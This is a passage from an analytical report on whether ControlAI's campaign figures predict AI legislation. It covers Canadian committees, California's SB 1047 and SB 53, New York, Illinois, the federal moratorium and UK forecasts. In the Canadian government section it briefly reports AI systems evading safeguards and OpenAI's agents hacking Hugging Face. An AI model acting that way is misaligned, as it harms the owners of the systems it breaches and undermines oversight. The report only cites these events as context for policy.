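ControlAI may well have influenced who testified, but whether it caused the study is less clear. The committee adopted the motion on 17 September 2025. On a page about its Canadian work that mentions events of February 2026, ControlAI says it had been briefing lawmakers there for "just over 9 months", so the briefings can't have started more than a few months before the motion. The motion also covered AI regulation in general.

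MIRI and the Future of Life Institute could also each report the same study as a success. A donor who added up the three groups' reported successes would count the study three times.

The committee has spent little time on the subject. One member said it had taken ten requests to get Solomon to appear, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026). The first four members to question him asked about a tax chatbot's frequent wrong answers, record-keeping, sexual deepfakes, the government's AI strategy and a subsidised data centre. In April the chair complained that competing priorities and "parliamentary gamesmanship" were delaying the AI study, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The committee does not appear to have published a report on the study since.

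ControlAI also testified before three other Canadian committees. The Commons industry committee finished its AI hearings in June, and Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, expected the committee's report in the autumn. The Senate transport and communications committee was studying AI in the communications sector. The Senate human rights committee published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and the summary begins with jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination. ControlAI notes that committees accepted its written submissions "as evidence", which puts them on the record but doesn't mean the committees agreed with them.

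Another Canadian study produced clear recommendations, which suggest that the balance of witnesses matters more than any one appearance. In April 2026 the Commons heritage committee made 13 recommendations on AI and culture (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*). One would stop developers from training AI on copyrighted works without the owners' prior consent. Geist (2026), in *AI Without Canada*, points out that most of the 43 witnesses came from rights-holders' organisations, cultural industry associations and similar advocates. Geist had himself testified, warning the committee against barriers that would keep Canadian works out of AI training data. He could count his appearance as a success, although the committee's lead recommendation went against him.

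Most of the witnesses were from the heritage group, and they made a request that the committee could turn into a recommendation. ControlAI and its allies had a few witnesses in a much broader study. Even a favourable report would only have been advice to the government.

### What the Canadian government did

Canada's government took several steps on AI in 2026 but did not pass a law restricting the most advanced systems. Its national strategy, published in June, aims for $200 billion in extra economic growth and for 60% of businesses to adopt AI by 2034, according to Open Canada's *The Human Dimension of Canada’s AI Strategy*. The strategy also gave $50 million to the country's AI Safety Institute. Ministers had introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes, and Solomon promised new privacy legislation.

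The Canadian government paid more attention to extreme risks in September, though none of the following is enacted policy. Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to build safer AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the body that monitors global finance, but Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported on 22 September that no such institution existed yet. Carney also joined other countries in signing a statement that called for stronger oversight of frontier AI and for UN members to explore a new international institution.

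The testimony may have helped prepare officials for these decisions, but recent events are a simpler explanation. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the statement refers to AI systems that had evaded safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and in September a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. A week later, Solomon was asked at a conference whether AI posed an existential risk and did not answer directly, according to *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (CityNews, 2026).

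Canada's first attempt to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022, never became law. Members of Parliament may now create a permanent committee on AI. Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, found interest across parties among members already overwhelmed by AI studies. Such a committee would probably invite more campaigners to testify, so their invitation counts could rise in 2027 just because there was one more committee.

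### When news coverage moves politics

The best evidence that news stories affect public discussion comes from an experiment by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Groups of outlets agreed to publish stories on the same broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and the researchers randomly chose when the stories would run.

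The stories led to about 13,000 extra Twitter posts on the policy area over a week. That is about 63% of a normal day's posts, or an average increase of roughly 9% a day. Because the dates were random, other events are unlikely to explain the difference.

This is strong evidence that even small outlets can increase public discussion of a subject when several of them cover it at once. It doesn't show that a single article would have much effect, and the researchers didn't measure what lawmakers did.

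In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006), Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed studies on whether media coverage changes what politicians pay attention to. The findings conflicted, partly because researchers measured different things. Those who looked at speeches or parliamentary questions tended to find more influence than those who looked at budgets or laws.

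Walgrave and Van Aelst expected coverage to matter more when many outlets run the same story, when the news is negative, and when the subject is dramatic and new. They expected it to matter less during election campaigns, when parties promote their own subjects more. Opposition politicians have more reason than ministers to take up bad news, because they can use it against the government. A later study by Walgrave and other colleagues found that coverage influenced parliament more than the government in Belgium in the 1990s.

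The attack on Hugging Face fits these conditions well because it was a dramatic, negative story that many outlets covered. An article about extinction risk, published in a week with no such incident, meets far fewer of them but adds just as much to a count of media mentions as an article about the attack.

The findings also suggest why media coverage predicts debates in the British Parliament better than it predicts new laws. Backbenchers can raise a news story in the Commons the week it appears, but the government decides which bills get enough time to pass.

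### ControlAI's media figures

ControlAI claims 18 media publications "resulting from our work" in its report for December 2024 to January 2026. Just over one a month is respectable for a new group with fewer than 15 staff. The total would count a front-page investigation the same as a brief quotation. It also depends on ControlAI's judgement that its work led to each item, which outsiders can't check without a list.

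The same report counts 14 videos made with online creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Only some subscribers watch any given video, and someone who follows three of the creators is counted three times. But people who don't subscribe can watch too, so a very popular video may reach more people than the channel has subscribers.

The audience could therefore be larger or smaller than 20 million. Views would be a better measure, and views by country better still, because British MPs have little reason to worry about viewers in other countries. Average watch time would show whether people stayed long enough to hear the campaign's argument.

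Viewers' later actions would be more informative than any of these. Over the same period, about 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to contact British and American lawmakers. If the videos had prompted all of them, that would be one person for roughly every 670 subscriptions. Many of them must have come from elsewhere, so the true rate is lower. ControlAI could estimate it by giving each video its own link to the contact page.

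A mention also doesn't mean that the outlet supports the campaign. In September 2026 the British radio station LBC published an article by Miotti, ControlAI's founder, on its website, calling for a ban on superintelligence. LBC added a note that the views were the author's and not necessarily its own. The article is too recent to be among the 18, but some of them could be similar. A newspaper editorial in favour of a ban would be stronger evidence that the campaign had persuaded people outside it.

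### Hostile coverage

RedState, a conservative American website, discussed ControlAI in a 2026 article attacking the campaign to ban superintelligence. The article called fear of AI a successor to "the global warming craze" and presented the American ban as an idea imported from Britain's left. It noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supports ControlAI, and suggested that powerful people in the AI industry wanted the bill for their own purposes.

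Some of the article's claims go beyond the evidence it offers. It repeats a claim that the bill Bernie Sanders introduced "was drafted in London", but the TIME passage it quotes in support says that ControlAI wrote the British bill and only "consulted on the U.S. one".

A search for ControlAI's name would return both the RedState article and the TIME report it quotes, and the two would look like the same kind of progress on a chart of monthly mentions.

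Hostile coverage can mean that a bill has become important enough to attack, but it can also make the bill harder to pass. Even in the new Congress, a ban would need some Republican votes to pass the Senate. A Republican senator who might have considered co-sponsoring it now has to expect that conservative voters will hear it called a foreign, socialist plan backed by an AI investor. President Trump had already called the warnings about AI a hoax.

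## The indicators set against AI bills that passed and failed

A few serious attempts to legislate on frontier AI have now succeeded or failed, so an evaluator can check what the indicators looked like beforehand. The table compares four American state bills that reached a governor, a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and the bill the British government promised in 2024. It records what an outsider could have known two weeks before the decision. The British bill has no decision date, so its row describes July 2024, when Labour took office.

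| Measure | Support an outsider could see | Governor or government | Leading developers | Outcome | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed both chambers; famous scientists in favour | No declared position | OpenAI against; Anthropic cautiously positive; Elon Musk of xAI in favour | Vetoed, September 2024 | Softened in August, then vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Passed both chambers; broad coalition in favour | No declared position, but the bill followed the governor's own experts | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI had not endorsed it | Signed, September 2025 | Lost audits; top fine cut from $10 million to $1 million |
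| New York RAISE Act | Passed both chambers | No commitment to sign | Industry opposition | Signed, December 2025, then amended | Lost its ban on releasing dangerous models; top fine cut from $30 million to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed both chambers; 89 co-sponsors | Governor had said he would sign | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Signed, July 2026 | Kept annual audits |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Passed the House inside a budget bill | White House in favour | Several of the largest in favour; Anthropic against | Senate removed it 99 to 1, July 2025 | Never became law |
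| UK frontier AI bill | Manifesto promise; large Commons majority | In favour | No text to judge | Not introduced by early December 2026 | No text |

A governor's signature counts as success in the table, but SB 53 is the only one of these laws fully in force. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois law's main duties, including audits, start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

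Hearings, polls and press coverage don't have their own columns because they would do little to distinguish the bills that passed from those that failed. All four state bills had committee hearings, which a bill normally needs before it can reach a governor. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, claimed in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support from both parties, but he gave no figures. There are no comparable counts of press coverage, though SB 1047, the only one of the four state bills that failed, was probably the most widely discussed.

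### SB 1047 and the volume of support

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether the models could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. They would also have needed to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have made developers liable for some harms (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

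SB 1047 was doing very well by most of the measures that campaigns report. The state Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly later passed it by 48 to 16. Its supporters included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited AI researchers, along with Hollywood figures, women's groups and youth activists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of the bills he received that year, so a forecaster who knew only that SB 1047 had reached his desk would have given it a better than 80% chance of becoming law.

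There were also warning signs. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill alarmed prominent Californian politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. On 17 September 2024, Newsom told a technology conference that he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He vetoed it 12 days later. Anyone forecasting two weeks before the veto would have missed those remarks, so the choice of cut-off date affects how useful the governor's position appears as an indicator.

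Only Governor Newsom, not the bill's endorsers, could sign it, and Wiener's statement after the veto suggests that Newsom had little part in writing it. Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's objections "when there was time to make changes". Passage by both chambers showed that legislators accepted the text, but it was weak evidence that Newsom did.

SB 1047 did attract attention. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about AI threats, then explained why he wouldn't sign it. A campaign could have quoted the remark as evidence of impact even though the bill had just failed.

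### How SB 53 differed

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. This pair of bills is the best comparison available because both had the same author and went to the same governor.

SB 1047 and SB 53 had similar public support. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 and the committee had approved an earlier version by 10 to 0. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, joined by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project on SB 53.

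The Senate's 37 to 0 vote in the spring of 2025 is a poor measure of support for regulating frontier AI, because the bill was then mainly about protecting whistleblowers and creating a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency rules for developers that summer, after the vote.

Newsom's part in preparing SB 53 was a better clue. After vetoing SB 1047, he convened a working group of academics and other experts to advise on frontier AI. In June 2025, the group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which Wiener put into his bill. Newsom still hadn't commented publicly on SB 53 when the legislature passed it, as Ha (2025) reported in *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Someone tracking only declarations of support would have missed that the bill was carrying out advice Newsom had asked for.

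The developers' position had also changed. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after giving SB 1047 only cautious support. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, but had argued in a letter to Newsom that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with California's. Meta called the bill a positive step when Newsom signed it. Among trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The bill became law despite this opposition, so a forecaster needs to know which part of the industry objects and how strongly.

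Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after its last major amendments and three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The endorsement was useful to someone forecasting Newsom's decision, but it came too late for a donor deciding in January 2025 whether to fund the campaign.

### The price of the developers' consent

The concessions in SB 53 probably helped to win the developers over. The Assembly committee described the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and listed the changes Wiener had made to reduce opposition. Among other things, he:

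- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- stopped protecting contractors who blow the whistle
- let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models confidential
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm

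SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a standard for the framework. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Companies have less reason to fight a bill that mostly requires what they have already promised.

This limits how a campaign should use developers' support as an indicator. If SB 53's supporters had treated Anthropic's endorsement as the goal, the easiest way to get it would have been to keep removing duties from the bill. An evaluator should record an endorsement with the text the company endorsed, and check whether that text still contained the provisions the campaign cared about most.

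### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Hochul did this to bring the act much closer to California's law. The original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

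Accounts of the audit provision differ. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Transformer report saying that industry opposition led to the removal of third-party audits from the RAISE Act. But *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York still required a single audit when a developer became large enough for the law to apply. Either way, the law required less than annual audits.

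Two weeks before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she and the legislature were still deciding what the law would contain, so the indicators that predicted her signature would not have predicted that. The signature alone would make the act look like a clear victory.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which resembles the Californian and New York laws but also requires annual third-party audits. TechNet objected in committee that auditors would have to make very subjective judgments without national standards. *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a trade group opposed the bill. Before the bill reached Governor JB Pritzker, he had said he would sign it, according to *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026).

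OpenAI may have accepted the audits because two large states already had similar laws, so most of the bill would require little more of it. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on the company's global affairs, told an Illinois Senate committee that matching laws in the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". The audits are also fairly limited. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, even if following it leaves a model dangerous.

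Another Illinois bill showed that a developer's support isn't enough to pass a bill. OpenAI initially backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, unless the developer caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it, and experts quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) thought it was unlikely to pass. Miller reports that OpenAI disowned the liability shield in May after a backlash. The backlash may also have given OpenAI more reason to support a stricter bill.

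### When the Illinois co-sponsors signed

SB 315 had 89 co-sponsors by the time it reached Pritzker, but most joined too late for that number to be evidence of why it passed, according to the dated record in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

| When they joined | Senate co-sponsors | House co-sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the day their chamber voted | 8 | 0 |
| On the day their chamber voted | 5 | 58 |
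| After that day | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 58 |

The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. The day before the Senate vote, the bill had 8 co-sponsors in a chamber of 59, and it ended with 89. Many of the later co-sponsors probably signed when they could already see that the bill would pass, so the final count was mostly a result of the bill's success.

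A better sign was that Emanuel Welch, the Speaker of the House, became the bill's first House sponsor on 21 May. He later handed the main sponsorship to Daniel Didech, but his involvement suggested the bill would get time for a vote. His sponsorship was known six days before the House voted, when the official count of House co-sponsors was still zero.

SB 315 also shows that bill numbers can be misleading. It began in January 2025 as a *shell bill*, one with little content that legislators can fill in later. A committee approved it 11 to 0 that March, more than a year before it had anything to do with AI. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced everything after the opening words with the AI safety law. The House passed the bill 16 days later.

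Transformer traces the proposal to SB 3261, introduced that February. Munis reports that SB 3261 also covered child safety and would have made developers liable for certain harms to children. LegiScan's summary of SB 315 doesn't mention duties towards children and notes that the law gives individuals no new right to sue. SB 315 kept the audits but seems to have dropped the child-safety provisions.

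A third bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, had the same name as the law. It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. An evaluator counting bill numbers could record one success and two failures in Illinois, even though the legislature enacted most of what at least one of the "failed" bills proposed.

### The federal moratorium

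Unlike the other measures, the moratorium was meant to prevent AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The White House supported the moratorium, and several of the largest technology companies lobbied for it. President Trump badly wanted the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

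A forecaster who relied on the positions of the executive and the industry would probably have expected the provision to pass. But 40 state attorneys general from both parties and several Republican senators opposed it. In the last days before the vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew her support and proposed removing the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Trump signed the budget bill without it three days later.

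The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he could no longer win. Many senators, like the Illinois co-sponsors, joined the winning side after the outcome was clear. Two weeks earlier, the fight looked close.

The moratorium failed in the Senate, before the budget bill reached Trump, so its failure does not show that executive support is worthless as an indicator. The White House's position was informative about whether Trump would sign the bill, but he could not enact the provision without the Senate. Newsom, by contrast, could stop SB 1047 by himself.

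### The promised British bill

Britain's government was in a better position to pass a frontier AI bill than any of the American campaigns were. Labour had promised one and had a large majority in the Commons. Yet the King's Speech of July 2024 said only that the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and ministers do not appear to have introduced a bill by early December 2026.

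The government had moved away from the idea by then. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without permission, but that isn't a ban on training.

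The British case shows most clearly that a government's stated position is not enough to predict a law. The government had promised a law without publishing a text or a date, so ministers could delay it or argue that existing law was good enough without rejecting a particular bill. Sobel's bill offered a specific text on superintelligence, and ministers declined to support it.

### Which indicators separated the outcomes

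Applying simple rules to the table shows how well each indicator would have done two weeks before the decision.

A forecaster who predicted that a measure would become law when, and only when, the executive had publicly backed it would have been right about just two of the six cases, SB 1047 and SB 315. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law although Newsom and Hochul had not committed to supporting them, and the moratorium and the British bill did not become law despite executive support. Public statements come too late in some cases and are too vague in others to be useful for forecasting.

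Support from a leading developer is a slightly better predictor. The rule that a measure becomes law if the company or its head endorsed it, and fails otherwise, is right for SB 53, SB 315 and the British bill and wrong for the other three. SB 1047 is a miss because Musk supported it and it failed. If his personal support doesn't count as a developer's endorsement, the rule is right in four of the six cases.

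The best simple rule is to predict that a bill will become law if both chambers have passed it, which is right for five of the six bills. But that accuracy is nearly automatic, since a governor can't sign a bill that the legislature hasn't passed. The rule's one miss is SB 1047, the bill forecasters most needed help with.

The volume of support is harder to turn into a rule for predicting outcomes, because campaigns counted it in different ways. SB 1047 had many endorsements and failed, while SB 315 had only 8 co-sponsors the day before the Senate passed it overwhelmingly. No obvious threshold would have predicted both outcomes.

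A different rule fits the outcomes better than any of these: a measure passes when everyone who could still block it has accepted a specific text. Newsom had stayed out of the drafting of SB 1047, but SB 53 followed his experts' advice. Hochul obtained the changes she wanted before she signed the RAISE Act, and Pritzker had agreed to sign SB 315. The Senate had not accepted the moratorium, and the British government had not published a text.

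This explanation is plausible, but it comes from cases whose outcomes we already know. It also needs information that an outsider may not have, such as the state of Hochul's private negotiations. Tossing a coin for each case would match all six outcomes about once in 64 attempts, so someone who tried enough definitions of a yes-or-no indicator would eventually find one that fit. The explanation needs testing on new bills, with the evaluator recording a yes or no before each decision.

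The effects of developers' consent and the governor's acceptance are also difficult to separate. Newsom may have signed SB 53 because Anthropic supported it, because his working group had recommended its approach, or because it was much weaker than SB 1047. The two bills differed in all three respects, so comparing them cannot establish which mattered most.

### Whether a failed bill predicts a narrower one

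SB 53 suggests that a defeat can be a step towards a law. The campaign got a frontier AI law within a year of SB 1047's defeat, but without much of what had made that bill strict. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster but dropped the requirement to be able to shut models down, the proposed Board of Frontier Models and the liability provisions. It also replaced the duty to test for dangerous capabilities with a duty to disclose how companies assess them.

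Newsom's veto message was a better sign of what followed than the bill's failure. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that he would work with the legislature on a new approach. He also announced that experts would help the state develop one. Wiener replied the same day that he looked forward to working with them. An observer in October 2024 could therefore see that the governor wanted some kind of law and that Wiener was willing to try again.

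The reasons Newsom gave were a less reliable guide. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller, more dangerous ones. Taken literally, this implied that the next bill would cover smaller models, but SB 53 also applies to models trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom also objected that SB 1047 imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, and SB 53 did ease that burden considerably.

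Other failed bills, including Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Lord Holmes's AI bill and Zero Hour's climate bill, have not yet led to a narrower law. SB 1047 is also unusual among failed bills because a majority of the legislature supported it before it was vetoed, so it is weak evidence of what happens after most bills fail.

Part of the moratorium could also become law through Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would still override weaker state AI laws. But Lau and colleagues report that the bill would require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. If Congress passes it, the law will regulate AI more strictly while keeping part of the moratorium, an outcome neither side would have called a victory in July 2025.

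### Why six cases can't give a likelihood ratio

The six cases are hand-picked, and people remember them because they got unusually far or attracted unusual attention. The table leaves out the many bills that never reached a governor, such as Utah's HB 286, which failed despite early support.

The cases also influenced each other, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't count as three independent successes. Wiener wrote both Californian bills and Newsom decided on both. New York amended its law to resemble California's, and Illinois copied much of both laws. Democrats controlled all three states.

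None of the six was a ban on superintelligence. The laws that passed mainly require companies to publish plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and OpenAI and Anthropic could comply while continuing to build more powerful models. A ban would hurt both companies much more, so their willingness to accept SB 315 is poor evidence that they would accept ControlAI's bill, or that a governor or minister would approve a ban over their objections.

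A single disputed judgment changes the likelihood ratio for developer endorsements. If Musk's support for SB 1047 counts as a developer's endorsement, endorsements were present in two of the three successes and two of the three failures. The ratio is then 1, which would make endorsements useless as a predictor. If his support doesn't count, the ratio is 2.

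## Estimating the chance of enactment from a campaign's report

An evaluator can get from a campaign's report to a probability in five steps:

1. Write down the outcome and a deadline.
2. Choose a base rate for comparable proposals.
3. Set aside the figures that only measure the campaign's effort.
4. Give most weight to the indicator nearest to the decision.
5. Update once for all the indicators that come from the same source.

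In ControlAI's plan for donors, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, over 200,000 messages from supporters and 22 media publications. These figures measure effort or attention, but they are useful as denominators, since 120 signatures from 130 meetings would be a much higher rate than 120 signatures from 1,000 meetings.

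According to the plan, 120 British lawmakers had by then signed the campaign's statement, and ControlAI had counted 21 public declarations. A declaration is a speech, article or major interview in which a lawmaker mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence, after a ControlAI briefing. That takes more commitment than a signature. Even if each declaration came from a different signatory, about five in six signatories had not made one.

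None of these figures measures a step very close to a decision. For the superintelligence bill, the closest indicator is the government's refusal to support it, which should count for more than the signatures.

### Counting one signal several times

Suppose 3% of bills in a legislature become law, and one bill has a long list of signatories, a debate and an amendment. Each of these is three times as common among bills that pass as among bills that fail. An evaluator who multiplies the three likelihood ratios gets 27, which raises the odds of enactment from 0.031 to 0.835 and the probability from 3% to about 46%.

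Multiplying is valid only if the indicators occur independently of each other, both among bills that pass and among bills that fail. If the signatories requested the debate and proposed the amendment, all three indicators may reflect only the fact that the campaign has some active supporters in the legislature. Counting that fact once raises the chance to 8.5%.

Most real cases fall in between. To find out how much a debate adds, the evaluator has to look only at bills that already have many signatories. If 90% of the successful ones and 75% of the failures had a debate, the debate has a ratio of 90/75, or 1.2, once the signatures are known. The table assumes the same ratio for the amendment.

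| How the evaluator treats the three indicators | Combined ratio | Chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|
| One signal counted once | 3 | 8.5% |
| Mostly overlapping (3 × 1.2 × 1.2) | 4.3 | 12% |
| Independent (3 × 3 × 3) | 27 | 46% |

ControlAI's results overlap in this way. Miotti and colleagues list two debates and an amendment as well as the signatures. The signatories include Alex Sobel, who proposed the "kill switch" amendment and introduced the bill; Ben Lake, who secured the Commons debate in November; and Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed shutdown powers in the Lords. Their actions add some information, because most signatories never propose anything. But a donor who has already allowed for 120 signatures should not treat each action as independent evidence.

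Support from people outside the campaign would add more evidence. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026. That call looks independent of the campaign, but the two may overlap somewhat, since Mondaq quotes Sobel alongside the committee's report.

### Two estimates for the United Kingdom

The deadline for both estimates is 31 December 2028, which leaves time for one or two more sessions of Parliament. The outcomes are:

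- *Binding duties*: a statute, or regulations made under one, is in force that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, limit their risks or get approval before release. A duty to report incidents does not count on its own.
- *Ban*: a statute is in force that makes it illegal to develop superintelligence.

An evaluator also needs to list what doesn't count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a good model. It excludes executive orders, non-binding guidelines, general technology laws, research funding and provisions that only define AI.

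Parliament has never passed a law of either kind, so neither has a direct base rate. But nearly all government bills pass, so the starting probability combines the chance that ministers adopt the policy with the chance that the law is then in force by the deadline. Every value in the table is a judgement made in early December 2026.

| Input (all judgement) | Binding duties | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that ministers adopt the policy in time, as it looked in summer 2026 | 20% | 2% |
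| Chance that the law is then in force by the deadline | 75% | 50% |
| Starting probability | 15% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio for the government's statements since September | 1.5 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio for everything ControlAI reports, counted once | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Estimate | 24% | 1.5% |

Labour promised binding duties and has the votes to pass them, so the starting probability should be well above that of a private member's bill. But IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports that the government left an AI bill out of its 2026 programme. Ministers often bring duties into force long after a bill passes, so even a bill introduced in 2027 could miss the deadline.

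The government's position has shifted somewhat since then. It rejected emergency shutdown powers in September but left room for narrower measures, and LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table. Associated Press reports that Burnham told MPs in November that the prospect of AI building better models without human involvement had "come a lot closer", but he proposed an international compact as the remedy. These developments make binding duties somewhat more likely. They leave the chance of a ban roughly unchanged, because the government's refusal offsets its growing alarm.

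ControlAI's figures get a higher ratio for the ban than for duties on developers because hardly anyone in government was considering a ban before the campaign. Ministers may well impose duties on developers for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Binding duties | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24% | 1.5% |
| Ministers half as likely to adopt the policy | 13% | 0.7% |
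| Ministers twice as likely to adopt it | 44% | 3% |
| ControlAI's figures carry no information (ratio of 1) | 21% | 1% |
| ControlAI's figures have a ratio of 3 | 44% | 3% |
| Signatures, debates and amendments each have a ratio of 3 and count separately | 88% | 21% |

The last row double counts by treating three facts about largely the same group of lawmakers as separate evidence, which moves binding duties from unlikely to nearly certain. Ignoring all of ControlAI's figures lowers the estimate for binding duties by only three points, so an evaluator with an extra week should use it to find out what ministers intend.

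The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of success. In October ministers proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents to a bill that will probably pass. If the amendment leads to a reporting duty on AI developers, an evaluator who had counted such duties as success could reasonably have put the chance above 50%.

Another way to estimate the chance of a ban is to ask what would make ministers change their minds. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster serious enough to transform British politics in time, and a 5% chance of a ban if it happens. That contributes one percentage point. If the chance of a ban without a disaster is 0.5%, the other 80% of cases add 0.4 points, for a total of 1.4%. These inputs are also judgements, but they show that most of the estimate depends on a disaster, which no campaign controls.

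Published forecasts offer little help, and there doesn't appear to be one for either British outcome. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* listed a 1% crowd forecast that the US would enact a substantive federal AI law before 2026, but only 26 days remained. Manifold's *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?* showed 20%, from about five people betting play money. That question covers a ban by any country on models comparable to GPT-4, so a law banning only superintelligence might not count.

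### ControlAI's $50 million plan

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI, with a budget of $50 million a year, would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence in the next few years. They estimate about a 30% chance with $500 million a year.

ControlAI says it would use the smaller budget to hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It would also match its British operation in every other G7 country and at the EU, and spend $16 million on advertising. At a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand views, that would buy about 1.8 billion views. ControlAI expects to grow its supporters from 180,000 email subscribers to 2 million people within a year.

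The step from all this activity to a ban has much less behind it. A note to the plan describes the probabilities as "produced mostly by gut feeling" and lists six barriers that the authors considered:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its cautious estimates, such as the number of views per dollar, turn out to be right.
- Its methods work at the larger scale, and it can keep raising the money.
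- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the US and two or three other major countries.
- The governments that champion a ban stay focused on superintelligence and extinction.
- The US, China and other major powers join, or the countries behind the ban can deter those that don't.

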